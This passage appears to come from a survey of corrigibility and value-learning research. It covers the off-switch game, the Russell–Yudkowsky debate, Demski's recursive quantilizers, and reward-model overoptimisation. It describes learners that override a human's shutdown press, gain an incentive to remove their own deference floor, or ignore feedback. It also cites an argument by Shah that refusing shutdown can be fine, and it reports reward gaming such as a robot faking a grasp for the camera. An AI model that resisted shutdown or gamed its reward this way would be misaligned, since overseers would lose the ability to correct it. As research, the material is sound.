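The obvious fix is to program the learner never to let the catch-all's probability fall below a floor of, say, 12%. The 8.2% threshold applies while the explicit hypotheses still give the plan a 1% chance of being bad. As that chance falls to zero, the threshold rises to 10%. With a 12% floor, the learner always gives a new plan at least a 6% chance of being bad, so it asks the human and stops if the human presses stop.

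The cost depends on whether the main model is right:

- **The main model is right and the plan is good.** Acting brings 10 and asking brings 9.5, because the human wrongly stops one good plan in 20. The learner loses 0.5 per plan on average, however much evidence it has.
- **Something else is true and the plan is equally likely to be good or bad.** Acting brings 0 on average and asking brings 4.5.

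The floor is therefore worthwhile if the model's real chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the loss from a bad plan were 100 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to about 1%. A floor seems sensible for plans that could do serious harm, but wasteful for choosing drinks.

It is also a fairly fragile source of deference. With a floor of 12%, the learner estimates that asking is only 0.1 better than acting, so it stops asking if each question carries a larger penalty than that. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reports a similar sensitivity in the models behind the off-switch game. Learners that accept correction can stop doing so after minor changes to the assumptions that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that her feedback carries no penalty. The post suggests treating willingness to be corrected as a matter of degree.

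The floor keeps the catch-all's probability from falling too low, but it doesn't constrain what the learner believes about a plan if the catch-all is true. Suppose the human approves the plan. Even if the catch-all is true, the plan now has a 95% chance of being good, so its overall chance of being bad falls to 0.6%. If she then changes her mind and presses stop, the learner still thinks the plan is about 90% likely to be good, and continues. It will ask about each new plan, but it may not let her reconsider one she has already approved.

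A capable learner may also want to remove the floor. With the catch-all at 12%, it expects a routine observation with probability 0.852 and a surprise with probability 0.148. Bayes' rule would lower the catch-all to 7.0% in the first case and raise it to 40.5% in the second, so on average it would stay at 12%. The floor turns the 7.0% back into 12%, and the average becomes

0.852 × 12% + 0.148 × 40.5% = 16.2%

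The learner can therefore predict that it will become more doubtful, on average, without any evidence to justify the change. It can also predict the resulting loss. At 7.0%, it would do better by about 0.15 per plan if it acted without asking, but the floor prevents this. Before it makes the observation, it would accept a loss of up to about 0.13 on the next plan to have the floor removed. This gives the learner an incentive to remove the floor, but it may be unable to act on that incentive if it can't change its own code or build a successor.

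*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the difficulty to that of remaining a rule utilitarian, someone who follows generally beneficial rules even when breaking one would do more good. Anyone who fully trusts their own judgement does better by judging each act separately. A stable learner would have to become confident about many things but never in certain parts of its own reasoning. According to the post, a toy prior with this property is easy to construct, but building the property into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

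A toy prior of this kind could give the catch-all the same predictions as the main model. Bayes' rule would then keep the catch-all's probability at 10%, and the learner would have no unearned change to remove. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a similar trick. But if the catch-all also predicts presses as rarely as the main model does, its probability stays at 10% after a press. The plan still looks at least 75% likely to be good, so the learner overrides her.

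If the catch-all instead assigns presses a higher probability than the main model does, it must assign approvals a lower one. One approval would then reduce the catch-all's own probability from 10% to about 5.6%, which is below the threshold for the next plan. Without a floor on that probability, a doubt that makes her objections count will weaken whenever she doesn't object. Yudkowsky's dilemma therefore applies to second-order uncertainty too.

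Some researchers avoid the problem by not basing deference on doubt. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference so that it can hold even when a system believes it knows better than people what is right or what they will later prefer. It also warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate utility with strict priority over the task, and proves that this works in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues also recommend giving a shutdown instruction strict priority, because the value of the task can outweigh any finite reward for obeying. They concede that such a preference is hard to learn from data. Designers would have to write the rule in themselves and get it right.

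### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Russell rejects the claim that the learner will end up with the wrong values. He says that a learner that starts from a weak prior and gradually converges will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while there is more to learn. In his view, the story in which an AI covers the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour requires a prior that gives probability zero to everything else people might want, and designers should not write such a prior.

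This answers the paperclip story well, but it answers the general argument less convincingly. A learner whose prior excludes no values still needs a human model, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any values fit any behaviour under some human model. Evidence about behaviour would therefore not rule out several candidates, and the learner would average over them.

Yudkowsky similarly replies that a learner stops investigating when further information is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before the learner is certain. For any rule that anyone knows how to state, he expects the average of the remaining candidates to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. This is a much stronger claim than saying the rule will be somewhat wrong, and he doesn't prove it in the exchange.

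Russell also argues that a nearly correct utility function would be good enough. Suppose the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, so that people get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. That is probably far better than they would manage on their own, and it would hardly matter that they couldn't switch the system off.

Whether this works depends on how one measures the difference. Russell measures it by the result, and on that measure his conclusion follows. But a learner can have nearly correct values and still get a terrible result. Suppose it values 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly, and the best of those 999 is worth 10. It thinks the remaining plan is worth 11, when it is really worth −100. A learner that maximises estimated value will pick that plan. Designers would need to know that the errors are small for the plans the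 learner would choose, and they can't learn that from an average over all plans.

Russell and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also disagree about how much progress it is to specify a method for finding values instead of the values themselves. The paper says this moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to get the method right the first time. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where guessing the answer is hopeless but writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. He says most of computer science works that way.

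Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress towards an AI that nobody would ever need to stop. But he objects that it isn't progress towards an AI that people can stop. If the rule is perfect, people don't need an off switch, and if the programmers leave out one line of code, the system won't let them add it later. Russell's algorithm also came with a proof, but nobody has a comparable one for a rule that learns values.

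Russell most directly challenges the option of refusing shutdown in order to learn more. He treats "do nothing and keep observing" as an action like any other, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. If the learner isn't certain that people would allow it to keep observing, for example because it is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it should let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem.

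Yudkowsky answers a related point by saying that the learner will foresee having all the available evidence, and will protect itself now so that it can act then. Russell's reply seems right for a learner whose candidate values include whatever people object to in its continued observation. If they don't include it, the learner will see no reason for people to object and will treat an objection as a mistake. The disagreement therefore depends on the learner's prior and its model of humans.

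They also disagree about whether anyone could build such a learner. MIRI holds that nobody knows how to put uncertainty about values into a system trained by deep learning. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that programmers control more directly, and points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, already includes old-fashioned search.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* says the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's arguments work if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's work if it can. The theorems on misspecification favour Yudkowsky on whether it can happen, since a learner whose candidate models exclude the true one can become ever more confident in a wrong one. They don't support his stronger claim that the result would be worthless to people.

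### Whether a good assistant should always accept shutdown

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning biases from simulated people, accepts that a learner of this kind won't always let people switch it off, and says this seems fine. His example is a toddler who, in a fit of anger, wishes its parents were dead. Parents who cared only about what the toddler wanted still wouldn't kill themselves, because that would be bad for the toddler.

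He also sees nothing wrong with a learner that eventually optimises a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect designers to leave something out, but this learner would first spend a long time finding out what belongs in the goal. A learner with billions of years ahead of it would gain by spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human values if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards.

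Shah therefore accepts most of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument but rejects the assumption that refusing shutdown is a failure. He has a strong case if the true values are among the candidates and the model of the human is right. Fully updated deference is then no more of a problem than a doctor disregarding a delirious patient. In the example where deferring was worth 5.5 and learning first was worth almost 6, the learner that bypassed the human would have served her better.

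But Shah explicitly assumes that the designers got the human model and the range of possible values right, and he says that nobody knows how to do this. He calls the approach "math poetry about what we want", meaning that it describes a good outcome but not how to achieve it. He also agrees that losing the off switch narrows the margin for error.

He doubts that a slightly wrong human model would lead to catastrophe. People give a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, including saying so, and a learner would have to misread all of it. This seems a fair point about the most obvious harms, but it is less reassuring about harms that people have rarely discussed or had to choose between, because the learner has little evidence about them and depends more on its human model.

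## Argument: whether doubt at every level escapes the regress

A learner that may have the wrong model of humans could doubt that model, the rule it uses to revise the model, and the rule it uses to revise that rule. Yudkowsky's claim that the problem recurs one level up applies to a learner whose doubt stops at some level, so some researchers want a learner that people can correct at every level. Probability theorists and moral philosophers have argued about similar hierarchies for decades.

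### Probabilities of probabilities

Someone who is unsure about her own probabilities might want to give them probabilities too. L. J. Savage rejected this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) for two reasons. First, she could average over the second-order probabilities to get a single number, which would then serve as her probability. Second, if a second order makes sense, it is hard to see why a third, a fourth and so on wouldn't. Savage thought that such an endless hierarchy would be difficult to interpret and would make the theory less realistic.

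A bag of coins shows how far the first objection goes. Half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. For the first flip of a coin from the bag, the probability of heads is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A fair coin has the same probability, so for a single bet the extra level makes no difference. But suppose the first flip is heads. The coin now has a 90% chance of being the kind that favours heads, and the probability of heads on the second flip is

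0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

For a fair coin, the probability would still be 0.5. Savage's averaging argument is therefore right about a single bet, but second-order probabilities change what a bettor learns for later bets.

We can add a third level by making the contents of the bag uncertain. Either 80% of its coins favour heads or 20% do, with equal odds. The probabilities for repeated flips of one coin are still 0.5 and then 0.82. But after a single head, a new coin from the same bag now has a 62% chance of landing heads, compared with 50% without the third level.

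An extra level of doubt matters only if it connects evidence that the levels below treat separately. Otherwise, averaging over it leaves a value learner's conclusions unchanged. A useful level would let an objection to one plan raise doubts about how the learner judges other plans.

I. J. Good, who worked with such hierarchies for much of his career, gave a practical answer to Savage's second objection. Probabilities do get vaguer at higher levels, but mistakes there usually matter less, and a statistician can stop adding levels when the work is no longer worth it. The bag example supports him. If a bettor uses 80% where she should have used 50%, her prediction for the first flip is off by 30 percentage points when the mistake is about the coin itself, 24 when it is about the share of coins that favour heads, and 14 when it is about which bag she has.

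This is encouraging for designers who worry about choosing exactly the right numbers, but it doesn't help with possibilities they have left out. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the bettor will give another head an 82% chance after every head, and tails will come up every time. Neither of the higher levels allows for a coin like this. The whole hierarchy is one large prior, so the theorems about learners with the wrong candidates still apply to it.

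Good's stopping rule also relies on a statistician outside the calculation who can notice that something looks odd, and a learner that has stopped deferring has no such person.

### The same regress in ethics

Moral philosophers run into this problem when they ask how someone should act if she is unsure which moral theory is right. She could choose the act with the highest expected moral value, but she might doubt that rule as well. She would then need a further rule for choosing between rules, and she might doubt that one too.

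Brian Weatherson avoids the regress by denying that there is a right or wrong way to respond to such doubt. Andrew Sepielli hoped that each move to a higher level would rule out at least one option, so that someone with finitely many options would eventually reach a decision, but he left the proof for later. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, accepts that at least one norm has to apply to people whatever they believe about norms. He gives this role to a second-order norm, roughly that people are justified if they do their best to act rightly given their doubts. Engineers do something similar when they hard-code obedience to a stop button, because the rule applies whatever the system believes.

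Philip Trammell tries to let the doubt continue through every level. In his framework, a first-level rule takes the values an act might have and returns a single value. A second-level rule does the same with the verdicts of the first-level rules, and so on. He proves that the verdicts on each act converge to a single value under these conditions:

- The person considers finitely many rules, and each gives a verdict in every case.
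- Small changes in the values that go into a rule produce only small changes in its verdict.
- The correct rule is the same at every level. Trammell calls this the Analog Principle.
- When the verdicts at some level differ, the act's final value lies strictly between the highest and the lowest. This follows from what he calls the Dominance Principle.

He also assumes that all the rules express value on a common numerical scale.

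Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12, and a woman is evenly split between two rules. Rule A takes the average. Rule B is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. At the first level, A gives 6 and B gives 3. At the second level, A averages these verdicts to get 4.5, and B takes the midpoint between 4.5 and the worse verdict of 3:

| Level | Rule A | Rule B |
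|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The gap between the values the two rules give the plan shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach 4. If her alternative is worth 5 for certain, the rules disagree at the first level but both reject the plan from the second level on. If the alternative is worth exactly 4, no finite number of levels makes the rules agree, although a short proof shows that the two options are tied. Trammell uses a case like this to show that going up a few levels and then stopping can fail to find the answer.

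The verdicts converge on a value that depends on how much she trusted each rule at the start. If she had given the cautious rule 10%, the plan would end up worth about 5.5, and she would choose it over the certain 5. At 90%, the plan would be worth about 3.2. She can learn from the convergence what follows from her doubts, but not whether those doubts were reasonable, and going up a level adds no evidence. Trammell doesn't claim otherwise, since he asks what she should do given what she believes.

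Some rules also never compromise between differing values. One is the worst-case rule, which values an act at its worst possible outcome. Trammell considers an act with a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and someone who gives 99% credence to the averaging rule and 1% to the worst-case rule at every level. The averaging rule values the act at 0.99, then at 0.98 one level up, and the value keeps falling. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, so she should prefer a certain 0.0001. If she also gives some credence to the best-case rule, which values an act at its best possible outcome, the range of verdicts never shrinks.

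A designer who wanted a value learner to doubt its decision rule in this way would therefore have to choose the included rules carefully. Even a 1% weight on strict worst-case planning could stop the learner from doing almost anything. Trammell shows that stubborn rules do less harm if levels without them occur often enough, but then someone has to guarantee that they do.

The common scale matters too. William MacAskill constructed a case in which each level rescales the values before passing them up, and two acts swap places in the ranking forever. Trammell replies that nobody should rescale one level independently of the others. This seems reasonable, but a value learner would first need a way to put very different theories of what people want on one scale.

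A learner that doubts both the facts and people's values must also choose whether to deal with the two kinds of doubt together or one after the other. In an example from Trammell, the learner judges each of two acts by its second-worst possible value. It favours one act if it considers every combination of facts and values together, and the other if it deals with the two kinds of doubt in turn.

Trammell can drop the second and third conditions, but only by continuing the hierarchy past all the finite levels. He concedes that people may rarely or never be certain of the assumptions that remain. His result still weakens the regress objection, because it shows that doubt at every level doesn't have to make a decision impossible. The remaining assumptions are also much weaker than a human model, since they don't include any claim about how people make mistakes. But such a learner would still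 need a human model to work out what its options might be worth, and an error in that model would pass through every level.

### Demski's learner with no final level

Abram Demski of MIRI looks for a learner that people can correct at any level. *Learning Normativity* (2020), the first post in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, takes language as its model. Nobody can write down all the rules of English, ordinary speech contains mistakes, and native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. A child can't treat stated rules, ordinary speech or native speakers' judgments as the final authority, yet nearly every child learns to speak correctly.

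Demski wants an AI system to learn what people want in the same way. It should treat any piece of feedback as possibly wrong, and people should be able to correct how it interprets their feedback. For example, it might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes means "bad". People should also be able to object to how it reached an answer, including how it handled earlier objections.

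Demski reaches these demands by going up the levels, from learning values to learning how to learn them, and so on. Each step helps, because people know something useful about every level, but it leaves a new rule at the top that someone has to specify. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* traces the problem to the lack of a perfect loss function, the score that a system improves during training. He proposes a single learner that covers all the levels at once, so that a lesson from one level can apply to the others.

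Existing methods meet only some of these demands. Designers can already have a learner treat a press of the stop button as uncertain evidence, but this only weakens the feedback. The learner still can't discover that a press means something else.

People could also inspect a learner's hypotheses and rule out the harmful ones. In ordinary Bayesian learning, ruling one out can raise the probability of others that are harmful in the same way. Suppose two such hypotheses have a probability of 10% each and a good one has 80%. If people rule out the first, the second rises to about 11%. Demski wants the learner to take the correction as a reason to distrust similar hypotheses.

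### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at such a learner uses a quantilizer. This is an optimiser that takes a range of options people think are mostly safe, ranks them with a value function, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of always choosing the best. In *Learning Normativity*, each option is a bundle of a value function, a range of safe options, a setting for how hard to optimise, and an answer to whatever the user asked. The quantilizer takes each of the first three from a different bundle and uses them to produce a new bundle. It repeats this until another round would make no difference.

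Many different results can be stable in this way, and the starting bundles determine which one the process reaches. As a much simpler example, suppose a new bundle is good if at least two of the three it came from are good. If 60% of the starting bundles are good, 65% are good after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after six. If only 40% are good at the start, the process still converges, but the share of good bundles falls to 0.2% after six rounds.

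A fixed procedure would have stayed at 60% or 40%. Letting the learner revise itself makes a good start better and a bad start worse, so it is safer than a fixed human model only if the designers can tell whether the start is good.

Demski identifies two serious problems with this first version. First, it translates people's feedback into changes by a fixed method, so what it learns about interpreting feedback doesn't affect how it responds to later feedback. Second, harmful bundles at the start could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults. By the time the process settles, the original bundles are gone, so people's objections to the result no longer correct its cause. People could remove harmful bundles from the initial set one at a time, but the learner wouldn't generalise from those corrections.

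In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply the first range of safe options and the first value function, which takes their explicit ratings literally. Later rounds can reinterpret the ratings. Suppose people rate a plan ten times, and six ratings are against it, all from just before lunch, while the other four are in favour. The first round counts six to four against the plan, but a later round that has learned to ignore hungry raters would count four to none in favour.

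Throwing away the ratings made before lunch is an improvement if those raters were only irritable. But if they had seen a fault report that the others hadn't read, the learner has thrown away the only informed objections. This is why Demski wants people's literal feedback to keep shaping the first round, so that people can always rule out systems that ignore them.

The method works best if people provide all their feedback before the process starts. In practice, they would watch the system during training and add feedback as problems came up. *Recursive Quantilizers II* warns that a partly trained system could then ignore feedback on important matters "about which it is sure we must be mistaken." Second-order uncertainty was supposed to prevent this failure, yet it could occur even in a learner designed to be uncertain at every level.

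One remedy is to restart training whenever people add feedback. A commenter on the post doubts that this solves the problem, arguing that bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting the rest if the order of feedback matters, and that the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time if the order doesn't matter. Demski replies that after a restart, the first round uses all the feedback together and later rounds use better interpretations of it, but the two didn't settle the matter.

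Restarting seems to deal with the problem of order. But the literal reading in the first round still determines which systems reinterpret the feedback, so it has to be good enough for the later rounds to improve on it. Demski also concedes that restarting every time would be impractical.

Repetition weakens the quantilizer's safety guarantee too. If the safe options carry a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance rises to at most one in 10,000. If each round starts from the previous round's results, the bound rises to one in 100 after the second round and 100% after the third, where it no longer guarantees anything.

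The true risk could be much lower, because each round might get better at spotting catastrophes. If the first round had a risk of one in 10,000 and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below one in 5,000. A commenter on the post suggests requiring such a reduction, but points out that the previous system would estimate the risk. A single bad estimate could then ruin every later round.

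Demski also expects many other value systems to be as internally consistent as the right one, and to attract the process as strongly. Agreement between the levels therefore doesn't prove that their values are right. He doubts that quantilizers are the right place to start.

The commenter who raised the problem of order also questions whether designers need learning at every level. The commenter argues that people are often bad at thinking about very abstract levels, and that a fixed way of interpreting feedback may be good enough if designers can notice when it fails and replace it. For example, a system could switch to a safe default outside an approved list of situations, and designers could lengthen the list over time. Demski replies that people don't have to give feedback at every level, because some lessons, such as not manipulating people, apply across levels. He expects any fixed way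 of interpreting feedback to fail in a sufficiently powerful system.

The commenter agrees about systems of unlimited power, but thinks a fixed interpretation could work for systems well beyond human ability, which could then help design the next generation. This plan seems reasonable as long as people can still replace the interpretation, but it fails if the system resists the replacement, as Yudkowsky argues it would.

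Another reader suggests that the learner should treat everything people give it as an attempt to communicate, including its own source code. It could then recognise a programming mistake, because it would know that the programmers had meant something else. Demski likes the idea but worries that the learner could never get beyond its built-in model of communication. The reader largely agrees, and says there is essentially no theory showing that it could.

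### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, questions whether there is a single right answer for the hierarchy to converge on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. A school that optimises for a 100-question test may end up teaching only those 100 answers. Steiner thinks people have no unique true values, whereas researchers usually apply the law to value learning by comparing what a system has learned with people's true values.

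A model in which a reluctant addict wants heroin and one in which she doesn't can both fit all the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't settle such questions, and Steiner argues that even the exact state of her brain might not. He therefore wants the learner to model people the way they want to be modelled. It would also learn from them what that way is, which of their preferences they endorse, and how to resolve conflicts between those preferences.

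In an example of Steiner's, ten models predict how much someone will like a meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10 and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so a learner that averages will serve this meal instead of one that every model rates at 7. Averaging would be correct if exactly one model were true and the learner didn't know which. But Steiner thinks several models can be acceptable at once, so the learner may give more weight to the pessimistic ones and avoid situations in which the models strongly disagree.

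The same approach could make a learner more willing to ask about a plan. Suppose the plan is worth +10 under nine models and −10 under a tenth. The average is +8, which looks good enough to act on, but a learner that acts only when its models roughly agree would ask first. If all ten models predict the same everyday behaviour, routine evidence won't remove the disagreement, whereas it quickly reduced the probability of the catch-all hypothesis.

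But if the learner allows strange enough models, some model will always disagree. It needs a list of reasonable models, which Steiner chooses by asking how people want to be modelled. Suppose a smoker says, "Treat the cigarettes I buy as lapses." A learner that relies on what people say will accept this and keep relying on what she says. A learner that relies on what people buy may conclude that she is just being polite, since she keeps buying cigarettes. Each way of modelling her supports itself, and adding another level of doubt only repeats the disagreement.

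Steiner accepts that his proposal refers to itself in this way and that where a learner ends up depends on where it starts. Some dependence is unavoidable, because designers have to tell the learner to study people's preferences instead of, say, what evolution favours. The closing post, *Goodhart*, says that the series does not solve alignment. The problems it leaves open include how simple the starting point can be and how a learner should change its own procedure in response to people's views about how they should be modelled.

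Steiner does make the learner's task easier, because if many ways of modelling people are acceptable, it only has to find one of them. A commenter on the series objects that his arguments show that people's true values are hard to find, but don't show that there are none. If people do have true values, a learner could satisfy Steiner's standard and still be wrong about them.

*Goodhart* also considers having people check the learner's plans, which works only while they understand what it is doing. In one earlier experiment, people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, but it put its hand between the ball and the camera, so it only looked to them as if it was holding the ball.

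Avoiding disagreement may also leave the learner little to do. A commenter on *Goodhart* points out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner's approach is still safer in one respect than relying on one fixed human model, because the learner can treat disagreement between models as a warning before anyone objects. But it gets this warning only if at least one model includes what the others leave out. In the coffee example, ten models that all left out how the woman had slept could agree that she prefers coffee.

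## Simulations and trained reward models: whether learners notice that their model is wrong

We can't determine from theory how often a learner's models all leave out the same thing, or how often the learner would detect the omission. Researchers have studied both questions in simulations, where they know the simulated person's true values, and in reward models, the neural networks that developers train on people's comparisons in RLHF.

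### A robot with the wrong list of features

The simulations of Milli and colleagues consist of many separate rounds. Each round offers ten actions, each with ten randomly drawn features. An action's worth to the human is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. After she orders an action, the robot chooses whether to obey. She is noisily rational with β = 2, where a higher β means a less reliable person. If she had only two actions to choose from and one was better by 4, she would order the worse one about 12% of the time.

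A robot with the right list of features obeys a person less and less as it learns how she weights those features. Eventually it follows only the orders that are actually best and earns as much reward as possible. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains over one that always obeys, but the longer it takes to reach that point, because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

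Geometry helps explain why robots with missing features obeyed too little and robots with surplus features obeyed more. If a robot knows only two of the ten features, we can draw the ten actions as points on paper and stretch a rubber band around them. Only actions at the band's corners can be best under some weights. With random features, about 5.5 of the ten actions are corners on average. The robot will never obey an order to take one of the others, however often the human repeats it, because no weights it considers would make that action the best choice. With ten features, all ten actions are corners, so any order could be right.

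Milli and colleagues test for orders of this kind during a trial period of obedience, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. A robot whose model has two features would fail to match a large share of the orders, so ten orders should nearly always be enough to reveal the problem.

The same geometry explains why the test can't detect a single missing feature. Ten random points are all corners in nine dimensions as well as in ten, so a robot that lacks just one feature will match every order, however long the trial lasts. This hardly matters in these simulations, because such a robot still earns about 95% of the reward it could have earned with the full list. Outside them, a missing feature might rarely matter but have a very large effect when it did, and the test would be no better at finding it.

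Irrelevant features can hide missing ones here too, as they can for Bobu and colleagues' robot arm. A robot with eight of the right features and five irrelevant ones has 13 in total, so it passes every time.

### A test that a confused robot passes

Carey describes a robot that passes the test and then does harm indefinitely. In every round, the human chooses between a good action and a bad one. The robot's model of the world treats the two as a single action, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it performs the bad one.

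During the trial, the human orders the good action every time. The robot records each order as the one action it knows about, which it would also have chosen itself, so its choices appear to match hers perfectly. After the trial, it acts on its own and does the bad action in every round. If the good action is worth +1 and the bad one −1, ten further rounds cancel the gains from a ten-order trial, and the losses then grow without limit. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every shutdown order while its record of predicting her stays perfect.

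A longer trial or a stricter threshold would not help, since the match is already 100%. The robot sorts actions wrongly, and the test compares her orders with its predictions only after that sorting. Checking whether she was happy with the results might help, but only if the robot could tell the two results apart. Carey doesn't estimate how common such confusions are, so the example shows only that good predictions don't prove that a model is good.

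### How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred values

Missing a fault in the human model would matter less if small faults led only to small errors in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study whether this is the case. They measure the fault in the model by the divergence between how a person acts and how the model predicts someone with her values would act, and the error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

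Their first theorem is a discouraging result about tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as setting a dial. For any such task, human model and set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, yet whose values the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

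In their example, a learner sees a person choose one setting on a dial that runs from 0 to 1. She chooses 1, so the learner infers that she likes high settings. She actually likes low ones, but a quirk makes her wildly overvalue a tiny region around 1. If this region is narrow enough, the quirk barely changes her overall behaviour, and the model's predictions are nearly right.

This person is contrived. If the quirk makes each setting in the region a billion times more likely than the model predicts, but the region is a trillionth of the dial wide, she would still choose a setting inside it less than once in a thousand times. The observation is "most likely" only in the sense that no other exact setting is more likely. Hong and colleagues therefore doubt that such cases come up in practice.

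They also prove a more hopeful result. On average over the data the learner might see,

squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

Here c is a positive number that measures how sharply the log probability of each action curves downward as the reward parameters change. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, or a distance of about 0.2. With c = 0.01 and the same divergence, the limit on the distance rises to 2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the human model is useful under this condition.

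The condition is that both the person and the model have such a c, a property known as strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in a reward makes an action less attractive, further increases can't make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this fails even in a simple maze, where going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Someone who goes up may therefore have either of two very different sets of values. Without a condition of this kind, Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a general guarantee.

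Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated people in mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Some underestimated how often a move would go wrong, some cared too much about the near future, and others were still learning the game. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from this behaviour. It started with a model of a nearly perfect player, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation into that model. This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer one number, and the researchers improved its model with the same policy that had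 produced the data. Designers don't have that policy in real applications.

*Human irrationality* reports less reassuring results for the model that most designers use, which assumes that people are noisily rational. In its simulations, wrongly assuming this did far more damage than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew about it. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may go to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a distant one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her. The two sets of results are compatible, since errors can shrink as the model improves and still be large for a model that assumes noisy rationality.

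The learner can't use the bound of Hong and colleagues to detect that its model is wrong either. It can observe how people act, but to calculate the divergence it would also need to know what the model predicts for someone with their true values, and it is still trying to learn those values. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

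### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

The learners in these experiments kept a single best estimate of the reward, as reward models usually do. A reward model scores answers to questions. Developers train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or they sample n answers from it and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. After enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

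An ensemble of reward models can provide a measure of doubt. Its members learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds, so they may agree on familiar answers and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement is a practical form of second-order uncertainty, because it suggests that the data did not settle the question and that the score depends on chance differences in training.

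Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five reward models. They can take the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five members give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5:

| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
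| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Averaging picks the disputed answer because a single member rates it highly. The other two rules avoid it.

When Coste and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped at random. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained the language model instead of selecting among its answers, they also needed a small penalty for diverging from the original model.

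This is strong evidence that disagreement can track one kind of error. However, the labels came from a larger reward model rather than people, and the noisy version added random mistakes but no systematic ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a wrong human model, which would affect every ensemble member in the same way.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about answers that a best-of-n search had picked out. When two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 answers,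 they chose different ones more than half the time.

Reward models that shared a starting language model disagreed much less. When one overrated an answer, the others tended to overrate it too, so ensembles worked better when their members had different starting models. In one test on summaries, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared starting model and 85.3% for a single reward model. These percentages come from a larger reward model trained on the same data, but a separate language model used as a judge also favoured ensembles.

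Even the more varied ensembles had blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which language models could raise their scores without the ensemble detecting a problem:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
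- They also copied twice as much text from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

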